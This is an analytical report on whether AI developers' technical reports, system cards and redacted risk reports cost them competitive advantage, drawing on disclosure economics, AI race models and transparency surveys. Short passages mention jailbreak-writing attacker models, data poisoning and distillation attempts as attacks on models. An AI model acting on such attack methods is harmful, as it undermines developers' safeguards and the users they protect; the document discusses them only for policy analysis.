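# The Competitive Cost of Detailed Technical and Safety Disclosure by AI Developers

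## The claim and the documents it concerns

Companies that build large AI models usually publish some information about what each new model can do, where it fails and how they tested it for danger. They say much less about how they made it. One reason they give is that a full account would show competitors how to build the same model, how the company tests its models and how far ahead it is.

The best-known version of the argument is a single sentence in OpenAI's 98-page technical report on GPT-4, published with the model in March 2023. The company cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of models on this scale as its reason for giving no further details of the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. Vincent quoted the sentence in The Verge the day after the report came out, in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s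 past approach to openly sharing research*, and found most of the early reactions to it negative.

OpenAI had given two reasons for its secrecy, competition and safety, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, soon ranked them. He told Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*, a report for Fortune, that the main reason for the secrecy was commercial, since the field was competitive and OpenAI wanted to make it harder for other companies to match GPT-4 soon. Safety would become a reason later, once models could easily do great harm. He also put competition first when he spoke to Vincent, adding that GPT-4 had taken nearly all of OpenAI a very long time to produce and that many companies wanted to do the same.

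Some observers suspected that OpenAI kept its training data private for a reason it had not named, the fear of lawsuits. Developers gather much of their training text from the web, and a good deal of it is probably under copyright. Artists and the photo agency Getty Images were already suing the makers of image generators over the same practice. When Vincent raised this, Sutskever replied that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI kept it private for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether the company could rule out pirated material in its data. Fear of lawsuits and fear of competitors would lead a company to withhold the same information, so an outsider cannot tell from the omission which motive applied.

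OpenAI has continued to publish little about how it trains its models, despite some second thoughts. On January 31, 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company was "on the wrong side of history" about openness, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). Yet in September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had two short, general paragraphs on how the company trained its new flagship model, followed by a long account of safety tests. Anthropic, its main American competitor, also discloses little about training. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article on Claude Mythos 5, lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

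### How developers make a frontier model

Following a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day) from raw text to release helps show what fuller disclosure would reveal to competitors.

The developer begins by collecting data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists web pages, material from partners, users' interactions with OpenAI's products, work that professionals produced for training, and synthetic data generated with OpenAI's earlier models. The developer then removes duplicates and screens out poor or illegal material. Someone who knew the exact proportions of the mix and the filtering rules could skip a long series of experiments.

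The next step is pretraining. The developer sets up a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function, and adjusts its numbers, called parameters, until it is good at predicting the next piece of a text. The architecture is how the network's parts fit together. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic in the run, and it accounts for much of the cost. A rival that knew the architecture and the training compute would know roughly what design to build and how much it would have to spend.

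A pretrained network continues text but is not yet a useful assistant. Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, told Kahn that the later stage, post-training, took the company about six months for GPT-4. People rated the model's answers, and OpenAI trained the model to give answers that were predicted to get good ratings, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers now also apply reinforcement learning to reasoning. The model attempts a problem, a grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. The valuable details here are which problems developers choose, how they design the graders and how much of each kind of practice the model gets.

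Developers test their models throughout this process. Anthropic, for instance, tests snapshots from different points in training, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, and lets outside evaluators examine some of them. Once a model is released, anyone who can pay for access can question it, so competitors can study its behaviour without any documents.

### Three kinds of document

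A technical report is a developer's paper on how it built a model and how the model performs. Its likely readers are researchers and engineers, some of whom work for competitors. The GPT-4 report already included a system card, and *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) traces to it the habit of presenting benchmark results (scores on standard tests), safety disclosures and limitations together. *OpenAI* (2024), an item-by-item audit by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), found that the report disclosed the main stages of training, the owner of the hardware (Microsoft) and the way OpenAI had filtered erotic text out of the data, but not the size of the dataset, the compute, the development time or the energy use. Disclosing the energy use would have let a competitor estimate the compute.

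A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Customers read it to decide what they can trust the model with, and safety researchers, journalists and regulators read it to check the company's conduct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, runs to more than 200 pages. It covers weapons, hacking, honesty, the model's apparent welfare and dozens of benchmarks. The passage on training data and process is less than a page long and describes the data as a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic sources.

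A risk report is a new kind of document in which a developer gives a reasoned assessment of how dangerous its models are. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, requires one every three to six months. Each report must set out the specific ways a model might cause a catastrophe, the evidence on each possibility, the safeguards, and the company's reasons for thinking the benefits justify the remaining risk. A system card accompanies one release, while a risk report covers every model the company has on the market and some that it uses only internally. The full text goes to the board, the trust that helps oversee the company, and at least 200 employees, while everyone else gets a redacted version.

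A redaction is a passage that the developer removes from the public version of a document. Anthropic gives four main grounds for redacting: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Intellectual property includes trade secrets, which are information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes steps to keep secret. Because of this secrecy requirement, Anthropic reserves the right to withhold a passage even from its chosen outside reviewers if sharing it would endanger the legal right to treat it as confidential, though it expects this to be uncommon.

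A redaction is material if the hidden content affects whether a reader should accept the document's conclusion about danger. Anthropic's policy similarly counts a report as "significantly redacted" if someone with only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether to agree with it. The company's leadership or its trustees make that judgement. A significantly redacted report requires an outside review only if it also covers a model that Anthropic considers "highly capable", which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls a very high bar. Reviewers may publish their criticisms but not confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. The 2026 redactions ranged from five passages that the evaluation group METR was allowed to read, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), to one whole incident, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic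 ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### What a competitor might learn

The information at stake falls into five kinds: architecture and compute, data, training methods, evaluation designs, and capability margins. OpenAI's 2023 statement covered the first three but not the last two, which make up most of a system card or risk report. Citing competition as a reason to cut a safety report is therefore a broader claim than OpenAI made then, and it needs separate evidence.

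Architecture and compute are the clearest examples of engineering detail, though companies disclose them inconsistently. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell Kahn how many specialised chips it had used for GPT-4. In 2026, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, the company announced that it had trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 of them in Texas.

The interests of rivals and outsiders conflict most obviously over training data. Schmidt, then vice president of design at the software company Nomic AI, told Vincent that people need to know what data a model was trained on to guess where it will fail, and compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car whose makers had never trained it in snow. The European Union now requires a public summary of training content, but the size bands are so broad that OpenAI could report only "more than 10 trillion tokens" of text (a token is a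 word or a piece of one), from which neither a competitor nor a worried customer would learn very much.

Training methods cover everything from the settings of the pretraining run to the graders in reinforcement learning. They overlap with evaluation design, because a task with a reliable grader can be used for training or testing. Evaluation design includes a test's tasks, grading and tools, and the effort made to draw out the model's best performance. OpenAI used attacker models to write jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round a model's refusals, and trained Astra to resist them. It kept one attacker out of training and used it to write half the prompts in its tests. A company that published such an attacker in full would reveal part of its training method and help people who want to break the model. But a poor score on a dangerous task is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get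 a good one, and outsiders can judge that only from the evaluation design.

A capability margin is how far a model is ahead of rivals' models, or below a danger threshold that the developer has set. In its September card, Anthropic reported that its new model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Outsiders need that finding. A margin over competitors is more commercially sensitive. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) noted that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed in its risk report that it had an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

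### How a competitor might gain

With its own chips and staff, a rival can use these kinds of information to copy another developer's methods, such as how it filtered data or graded reasoning exercises. Even a vague description may help, because knowing that an approach worked helps a research team decide what to try. How much it helps depends on the reader. A company with a vast computing cluster can act on a training recipe at once, while a start-up may lack the computing power to use it.

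A competitor can also distil a model, which means training its own model on the other's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities. This is common within a single company. Kahn reported that OpenAI used GPT-4 to generate conversations for GPT-4's own fine-tuning. Distilling another company's model requires many of that model's answers, which a competitor gets through the product. A system card may print a few sample answers, and its scores may show which model is worth imitating, but it doesn't supply enough material for training. Companies therefore also defend against distillation at the product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5, in a passage that a reader copied to Hacker News, mentioned interventions against distillation attempts and pointed out that using Claude to develop competing models already broke the company's terms of service. Cutting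 paragraphs from a safety report would do almost nothing to prevent distillation.

Finally, a rival can change its pace or strategy after learning where the others stand, without copying anything. A company that discovers it is behind may hurry its next release or move money into the area where it trails. Anthropic's policy makes its own pace depend partly on its competitors' progress. If it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it commits to delaying development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether it is in that position. Disclosures that reveal the size of a company's lead could therefore cause a careful leader to slow down.

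So a document can help rivals copy and can change the pace of development, but it does little to help distillation. Whether it has a serious effect depends, for each item in it, on what a rival learns that it would not soon have learned anyway. Rivals also learn by running their own experiments, hiring one another's staff and using one another's products. Any competitive harm to the company is the loss of some of its lead time, the months between one developer reaching a capability and a rival matching it.

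Keeping benchmark scores secret protects little once a model is on public sale, since a competitor can buy access and measure most of them itself. The figure of 100,000 chips shows the scale of OpenAI's effort but not the training compute, which also depends on how long the chips ran and how fully the company used them. Keeping the exact design of a grader secret protects more, because a competitor can't simply read it off the finished product and might need many failed attempts to make one as good. The existence of Anthropic's unreleased model falls somewhere in between, since competitors would have learned of it on the day of its release and the risk report told them earlier.

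## Theory: when disclosure costs a firm and when it speeds a race

Economists began to model corporate silence around 1980, starting with sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist selling closed boxes of apples. Buyers know that each box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie, because a buyer can count the apples later and claim on a warranty. A sensible buyer who hears nothing concludes that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have gained by announcing "at least three". By the same reasoning, buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly six, so the seller does best to disclose the true number.

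Economists call this result unravelling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with students whose grade averages run evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. At first, only those above 3.8 report theirs. Employers then assume a silent student has a 2.9, the average of the rest, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 gains by reporting. That lowers the average of the silent students to 2.45, which prompts another group to report, and so on until no silent student would gain by reporting. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman and a buyer who assumes that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable, an attitude Milgrom called "extreme skepticism".

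If AI developers were like the apple seller, they would publish their test results without being forced to. A developer that left a bioweapons test out of its system card would look as though its model had failed, so it would choose to publish the result. Grossman asked what a law compelling disclosure would add to a law against lying, and in his model it adds nothing.

Teaching slides from Duke University (2025) give two conditions for the result: the firm always has the information and the market knows it, and disclosure is free. Buyers must also be able to check the seller's claims. Milgrom needed a stronger condition, that a buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". System cards meet these conditions unevenly. Anyone with access to a released model can rerun a public benchmark on it, but hardly anyone outside the company can rerun a test on a mid-training snapshot.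 Readers also can't confirm that the developer ran only the tests it published.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports as many of the most favourable items as the buyer can absorb, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported. A developer probably does something similar when it picks a dozen benchmarks for a launch announcement. But unlike Milgrom's buyer, the announcement's readers don't know how many results there are in all, so even very suspicious readers can't work out how much to discount the ones they see.

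### A price on disclosure

Robert Verrecchia, an accounting scholar, dropped the assumption that disclosure is free in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). He supposed that telling the truth costs the firm a fixed amount, c. This is the proprietary cost, the profit a firm loses when rivals use information it has disclosed. Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, presents the model as the sale of a company. The manager privately learns what the firm is worth and may stay silent or tell the truth. If he tells the truth, the market pays the true value minus c. If he stays silent, it pays the average value of all the firms that stay silent. Good firms therefore disclose and poor ones don't, and the dividing line T is the value at which a manager is indifferent:

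T − c = the average value of the firms at or below T

Suppose a firm's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average value of firms below the threshold T is then T/2, so T − c = T/2 and T = 2c. With c = 0.1, the threshold is 0.2, so the lowest fifth of firms stay silent and the market values each of them at 0.1. A firm with a value of 0.5 would get 0.4 by disclosing and 0.1 by staying silent, so it discloses. If c rises to 0.5, even the best firm gains nothing by disclosing, so no firm does.

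Now let quality stand for how well a developer's safeguards hold up, and c for what the developer loses by describing them in enough detail to prove their quality. Take two developers in the silent fifth, one at 0.18 and one at 0.02. Outsiders cannot tell them apart, so the market values both at 0.1. The developer at 0.18 stays silent to protect its secret. If it lost nothing by publishing, it would publish and be valued at 0.18. The developer at 0.02 stays silent because its safeguards are bad, and the market overvalues it because it is grouped with better developers.

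They are worse off still if they don't know c. A silent firm is worth 0.05 on average if the cost is 0.05, and 0.3 if the cost is 0.3. Suppose the true cost is 0.05 but a developer has convinced everyone that it is 0.3. People will then value the developer at 0.3 if it stays silent, so it will publish only results better than 0.35, instead of everything above 0.1. A developer therefore has a motive to exaggerate how much its competitors would learn, even if it also has real secrets. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) reach a similar conclusion through legal analysis in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*. They argue that when software makes consequential decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job, nobody should accept its makers' claims of trade secrecy at face value, because secrecy can also shield self-serving choices.

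Uncertainty about c would matter less if readers could be sure that the developer had information to disclose. In models by Dye (1985) and by Jung and Kwon (1988), which Jiang also sets out, disclosure is free, but there is a probability p that the manager has no information, and he cannot prove that he has none. Because a silent manager may be uninformed, investors don't assume the worst, and managers with bad news can stay silent. With quality again anywhere between 0 and 1, Jiang's equation gives a threshold of √p/(1 + √p), below which managers don't disclose. If outsiders think there is a one-in-four chance that a developer never ran a certain test, developers with results in the worst third can stay silent. If the chance is one in a hundred, the worst 9 per cent still can.

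This model fits safety testing fairly well, because tests for dangerous capabilities are expensive, the methods are young, and a developer may plausibly not have run a given test. The remedy it implies takes little effort. If a developer publishes in advance the list of tests it will run, and confirms afterwards that it ran them, p falls towards zero and the pressure to publish the results returns. The list needn't include the details of how any test works.

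### Where a fixed cost misleads

A single cost c is a simplification, because competitors respond differently to different kinds of news. In Smith's lecture, the effect of disclosure depends on whether good news for the firm is good or bad news for its rivals. If a company reveals a breakthrough that belongs to it alone, rivals may produce less, so the company gains twice by announcing it. If it reveals that demand for everyone's product is strong, rivals expand and the announcement hurts the company. The effect also depends on how firms compete. In a 1993 analysis by Darrough, companies that compete on quantity prefer to keep news about demand private and share news about their own costs, while companies that compete on price prefer the opposite. Smith concludes that the predictions are too sensitive to assumptions to test easily.

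Capability margins present this difficulty, since revealing a long lead might discourage a smaller company from entering the market or convince a larger one that the prize is worth chasing. In Darrough and Stoughton's (1990) model of an established firm facing one possible entrant, the firm discloses everything when the entrant would probably come in anyway, because it has little left to protect. It withholds information when entry is expensive or prospects look poor, since disclosure might then persuade the entrant to come in. By that reasoning, keeping a lead secret should have been most valuable before large companies committed to building frontier models, and should be less valuable now that several have. Training methods are a simpler case. Smith allows that it may be fair to treat the cost of disclosure as constant when disclosure gives a rival details that help it directly, as a training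 recipe does.

A developer may also keep quiet because it doesn't know who will read what it discloses, as Bond and Zeng propose in *Silence is Safest* (2018). A finding that a model is very good at breaking into computer networks might please an investor and alarm a regulator. Bond and Zeng also cite a study in which restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not post them, while restaurants with somewhat lower ratings did, to distinguish themselves from those rated lower still. Silence from a market leader may therefore be a sign of confidence, which makes it still harder to interpret.

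Developers nevertheless publish more bad news than these models predict. For example, Anthropic has admitted that its model could help make known chemical or biological weapons. Smith cites Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma (2020), who found that the standard models could not account for the number of bad forecasts that managers volunteer. The models assume that managers care only about today's price, but real managers also care about reputation and lawsuits. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) models the fear of lawsuits. In that model, a firm that risks litigation for hiding bad news volunteers less good news, and investors can take its silence as a favourable sign. Marinovic and Varas suggest that strict law may be an efficient way to get information out, particularly proprietary information. A duty to report only bad safety results would work in this way, and would leave a developer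 with good results free to keep its methods secret.

### What an item costs

To say how large c is for a particular passage in a system card, one has to work out what a rival would do with it. The loss is one of lead time, and a rough estimate needs three numbers:

cost of disclosing an item = months of lead lost because of it × value of a month of lead × probability that knowledge, rather than compute or staff, limits the rival

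Suppose a rival that reads about a new training method would get it working four months sooner than it would alone, a month of lead is worth $100 million in profit, and there is a 50% chance that the rival is held back by a lack of know-how. Disclosing the method then costs the developer 4 × $100 million × 0.5 = $200 million. Disclosing a safety test result, such as the share of jailbreak prompts that got through, might save a rival three days, or 0.1 months, since it could run a similar test on the released model. The rival is also unlikely to be held back by not knowing the result. If the probability of that is 0.2, disclosure costs 0.1 × $100 million × 0.2 = $2 million.

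The training method loses value as rivals find it for themselves. If the chance that a given rival still lacks it halves every three months, that chance is one in sixteen after a year. The expected loss of lead is then a quarter of a month, and the cost is $12.5 million.

| Item (illustrative figures) | Months of lead lost | Value of a month | Probability that knowledge limits the rival | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
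| New training method | 4 | $100 million | 0.5 | $200 million |
| Safety test result | 0.1 | $100 million | 0.2 | $2 million |
| The same training method a year later | 0.25 | $100 million | 0.5 | $12.5 million |

The $100 million is a guess, and the true figure for a large company could be many times higher. Changing it would scale every row equally and leave the ranking the same. The ranking depends on the months, which readers can check against how quickly rivals matched earlier models.

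The probability in the last factor is easy to underestimate when a rival is short of chips. Some methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given performance, and these are worth more to a company short of chips than to any other. They raise its effective compute, the computation it would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. For such methods, the probability should be high even when the rival's evident problem is hardware. The formula also treats items one at a time, but a rival may learn more from a data mix and a grader design together than from the two separately. A document could therefore weaken the developer's competitive position even if each paragraph would be harmless on its own.

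If the cost of disclosure falls over time, the Verrecchia threshold falls too, and firms that had withheld information begin to disclose it. Zhu, in the teaching slides *Verrecchia (1983)*, links this possibility to delays in companies' financial reporting. AI developers could likewise publish their methods a year late at a small fraction of the original cost. That would help researchers, but it would do much less for someone deciding whether a model is safe to release, because the decision would be a year old by then. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises a later paper by Verrecchia, in which a firm suffers more from withholding information the more precise that information is, and so discloses it more readily. A developer with a vague and immature safety test therefore has less reason to publish the result than one with a good test.

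### Races and what the runners know

The costs discussed so far fall on the developer, but information about who is ahead may also change how much care everyone takes. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability x at random between 0 and some maximum µ, then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

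The maximum ability, µ, sets how much ability matters compared with recklessness. A team that drops every precaution gains one point, so with µ = 2 the ability gap between two teams can be up to twice that large.

Armstrong and his co-authors compared three states of knowledge. With two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give no risk of disaster when nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. The risk is 33 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent when everyone knows everything. A team that knows only its own capability takes few risks if it is strong, since it expects to win anyway, so a reckless winner emerges only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the leader drops its precautions whenever the runner-up is close, even if both are strong. With e = 1 the leader's safety level equals its lead, so a lead of 0.2 means a 20 per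 cent chance of success and an 80 per cent chance of disaster. The risk is higher when capabilities are public because two teams are more often close together than both weak.

In the same model, public capabilities can also be safer than private ones. With e = 0.5 and µ = 1, so that the teams are less hostile and ability counts for less, the risk is 56 per cent when capabilities are private and 42 per cent when they are public. The paper therefore recommends sharing more knowledge in some conditions and keeping it secret in others, and notes that secrecy hinders the trust that agreements between teams require. The no-information case is the safest throughout but has little bearing on frontier developers now. It described researchers in 2013 who didn't know which route to AI would work, whereas a company that tests its models during training knows a good deal about its own position.

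In their model the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this certainty with luck. They analysed two states racing for a military technology, and gave a state whose performance is k a probability of winning that depends on a number m, the decisiveness of the race:

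probability that state 1 wins = e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. If state 1's performance is 0.1 higher, it wins 52 per cent of the time when m = 1, 65 per cent when m = 6 and 99 per cent when m = 50. The 2013 model is the extreme case, where m is infinite.

Revealing capabilities has two opposite effects. States that find they are far apart compete less, while states that find they are close cut corners on safety. The second effect outweighs the first only when the race is very decisive. In the case that Emery-Xu and his co-authors plotted, public information is riskier than private information when decisiveness (m) is above about 6, and safer below that. When luck plays a large part, dropping precautions gains a state little, and a leader who can see a close rival has less reason to do it.

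They illustrated the model with four historical cases:

- **A large gap, privately held information.** In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States believed that it was behind and built quickly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4.
- **A small gap, public information.** The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed Washington how close the competition was. It revived its own delayed satellite programme and reached orbit four months later.
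- **A small gap, privately held information.** South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had made five more by 1990, all in secret, and its rivals did not start a race.
- **A large gap, public information.** Most countries that could build nuclear weapons have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, knowing how far behind they would start.

The four cases were chosen to fit the theory's four categories, so they illustrate the theory but don't test it. The missile case is the most useful for AI, because Khrushchev's claim of a lead was false and nobody in Washington could check it. The claim did nothing to calm the other side. An AI developer that claims to be far ahead without evidence its rival would believe may likewise make the rival hurry.

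How well the models apply to AI companies depends on several assumptions. The models assume a single prize, while AI companies release a model every few months and share the customers. Sharing customers suggests a low m, but m could be high if an early lead in automating AI research let one company pull away from the rest. The basic models also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and his co-authors relaxed this assumption and found that states take less care when the loser's precautions also count, because each state relies partly on the other's. If the two sides' precautions count equally and enmity is 0.9, the level of safety in the no-information case falls to 55 per cent of what it would otherwise be, unless it was already at the maximum. That version is closer to AI, where the second-placed company's model is also on sale and can do harm.

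The models are also about one kind of information, the capability margin. They barely apply to filtering rules or grader designs, except that a laggard who learns them may catch up. In the technology races that *Safety Not Guaranteed* analyzes, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Disclosing a recipe could therefore affect safety by helping a laggard close the gap. The margin between released models is already nearly public, so rivals learn about it from a safety report mainly when the report covers an unreleased model, as Anthropic's did in August 2026. Even then the effect could be good, because a leader who learns that no rival is close may slow down, as Anthropic has conditionally promised to do when it is clearly ahead.

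In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom, a co-author of the 2013 model, distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good in both the short and the long run. Openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could make the race closer around the time when advanced AI arrives, until a developer could no longer win while using any safety method that took extra time or reduced performance. He also noted that competitive pressure could make development entirely closed and prevent proper public oversight, according to *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an early draft of the 2023 model. A technical report is mostly science, while a system card mixes safety techniques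 with capabilities, so on Bostrom's view parts of the same card could deserve opposite treatment.

### Whose cost

In Verrecchia's model, disclosure is a pure loss to the firm on average, because it has a cost and the market prices firms correctly on average with or without it. With a disclosure cost of c = 0.1 and four fifths of firms disclosing, the average firm loses 0.08. Smith points out that firms would prefer to commit in advance to never disclosing. He adds that disclosure may still benefit society, because the information that harms the firm may help somebody else.

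In the earlier example, disclosing a training method cost its developer $200 million. Suppose, again for illustration, that the rival earns $150 million more as a result and that customers gain $120 million from cheaper or better models. Society is then $70 million better off, although the developer's loss is real. If the rival's faster progress also raises the chance of an accident costing $1 trillion by one in ten thousand, the expected loss is $100 million, and society is $30 million worse off. Whether disclosure benefits society in this example therefore depends on a probability that nobody can measure to anything like that accuracy, and the developer's loss doesn't help estimate it.

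Over the longer term, disclosure may also discourage research, because a company that expects to lose its methods as soon as it finds them may spend less on finding them. Cofone and Strandburg accept that exposing trade secrets can reduce innovation, but they weigh this against the improvements that competitors may build on what they learn, and they want regulators to consider social costs instead of the company's private ones. They were writing about loan and hiring software, where the worst a competitor can do with the secret is copy it. For frontier AI, their argument also needs to account for the risk that a competitor who copies successfully will shorten the time available to make the technology safe.

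People disagree about disclosure partly because they disagree about that term. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by California's governor, lists competition, accountability and public trust among the things that greater transparency can advance. Someone who fears a race would count the same increase in competition as a harm. The two sides should find it easier to agree on the safety test result in the table. It costs the developer $2 million, barely helps a rival to build anything, and shows the public whether the safeguards work.

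When information is important for judging safety but disclosing it would hurt the developer's competitive position, Cofone and Strandburg suggest varying the audience, since competitors, regulators and the public want different information for different purposes. If a regulator reads the full account of a test and keeps it confidential, the developer loses almost no lead time. The public must then rely on the regulator's verdict, and a developer with good safeguards gets credit for them only if people trust that verdict.

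## Company statements, interviews and trade-secret claims in law

Developers know better than anyone else what a rival could do with their documents, but in the disclosure models described earlier, they also gain when outsiders overestimate the threat. Their statements about competitive harm are therefore best judged, like any interested witness's testimony, by how specific they are and whether the developers act as though they were true.

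### Reasons for leaving answers blank

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, collects many such statements. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a developer discloses the size of its training data. Seven companies filled in the form themselves. The researchers filled it in for the other six, including Anthropic, from public documents, and then let every company respond to its scores.

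Anthropic gave the same explanation for 27 of the 100 indicators, saying that the information is proprietary and that the company withholds it "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". That explanation is unlikely to be equally true of all 27, and readers can't tell from it which of them matter. Amazon acknowledged that it did not disclose 33 items. Google's testimony is the most useful because the company acknowledged 30 gaps and gave specific reasons for some of them.

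Google cited data poisoning as its reason for withholding details of its training data. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material where a developer is likely to collect it, so that the model learns something harmful. A list of sources would show the attacker where to plant it. That is a fair reason to withhold the names of small websites that anyone can edit, but a poor reason to withhold the dataset's total size or mix of languages, and Google scored nothing on those either.

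Google cited trade secrets and reverse engineering as concerns about disclosing compute and architecture. It objected to publishing FLOPs (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps counted to measure training compute) because the number, together with the parameter count, "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach". It added that rivals could work out more if they also had the architecture and a summary of the training data.

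The arithmetic behind this worry is simple. For a network of the standard design that reads its training text once, a common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

so anyone who knows two of the quantities can estimate the third. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed training compute of 6 × 10²³ FLOPs and a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens. Dividing the first figure by six times the second gives about 83 billion parameters. (In 2025 AI21 disclosed neither figure.) The result is useful to a rival because it shows how the developer balanced the size of the network against the amount of data, a choice that otherwise takes a series of trial runs to settle.

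The rule works less well for frontier models because many of them use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and a good deal of compute now goes into reinforcement learning, which the formula leaves out. Google's argument also concerns a combination of figures, so by its own reasoning, publishing the compute alone would give away much less than publishing it with the parameter count. Google published neither. It said the risk outweighed the benefit but did not say how many months a rival would save.

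Google's other reasons had less to do with imitation. It called the total cost of developing a model highly confidential business information, cited the lack of a standard method for reporting environmental impact, and said that some effects of its models after release were hard to measure. None of the reasons that Wan and colleagues list concerns safety test results, although Google was one of the nine companies that earned no point for publishing risk evaluations at release.

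IBM and the business-software company Writer did disclose their compute and costs. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pretraining run. Wan and colleagues conclude from such contrasts that secrecy is largely a matter of organisational choice. That seems to me only half right about Google, since a small model for business customers contains much less that a frontier rival would want to copy. The companies that disclosed the least about compute also probably used the most, as one would expect if the secret were valuable.

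### What vendors call their edge

People can reveal more in interviews than on a form, particularly when they are anonymous. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studied companies that sell AI systems to American state and local governments. These vendors fill in a FactSheet, a set of 23 open-ended questions about a product's design, data and testing. The GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies unrelated to the research centre GovAI, wrote the questions and keeps a public registry of the answers.

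The researchers interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies, for about 20 hours in total, and grouped what they said into themes. They also collected 39 completed FactSheets. Two researchers scored each one from 1 to 3 on four subjects, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, and settled disagreements by discussion.

Vendors described three things as core competitive assets: prompt engineering (the wording of a product's standing instructions to its model), internal heuristics (the working rules built into the product) and their approach to fine-tuning (further training of an existing model for a particular job). One vendor said the things to keep off the FactSheet were "our methods... that's our edge". Others worried that competitors could reverse-engineer a system's logic from public documents. Freedom-of-information laws added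 to this worry, because vendors assumed that anything they wrote to an agency would become public. One said, "What you're putting in could get right into your competitor's hands."

These fears are believable because most of the vendors are small. Eight of the nine had 50 employees or fewer, and many vendors rent their models from larger developers. If two vendors rent the same model, good instructions may be most of what separates their products, and a rival could copy them in an afternoon without buying any chips. A frontier developer's methods are harder for a rival to use. The interviews therefore support the general claim that methods are worth hiding, but they can't show how much a company like OpenAI would lose by describing its own.

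The FactSheets also left out information that nobody had described as a competitive advantage. Of the 39 FactSheets, 21 reported no performance results, though 18 of those 21 mentioned a way of measuring performance. Twenty-two got the lowest score for their description of training data. Disclosures of intended use scored highest, probably because they also serve as advertising. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its FactSheet, and several answered the question about performance with figures on how much time the product saved.

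Vendors sometimes did not know the answer. A company that builds on someone else's model usually can't see that model's training data, so leaving that field blank doesn't show that the company is protecting its own secrets. Other vendors saw an advantage in openness. One told the researchers that in state and local government, sharing more had tended to bring more opportunity, and most of the vendors supported stricter evaluation as a way to stand out. The sample was small and came from organisations already taking part in the coalition or dealing with its documents, and the researchers volunteered there. Vendors who refuse to disclose anything are therefore probably missing from the sample.

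### What the law lets developers withhold

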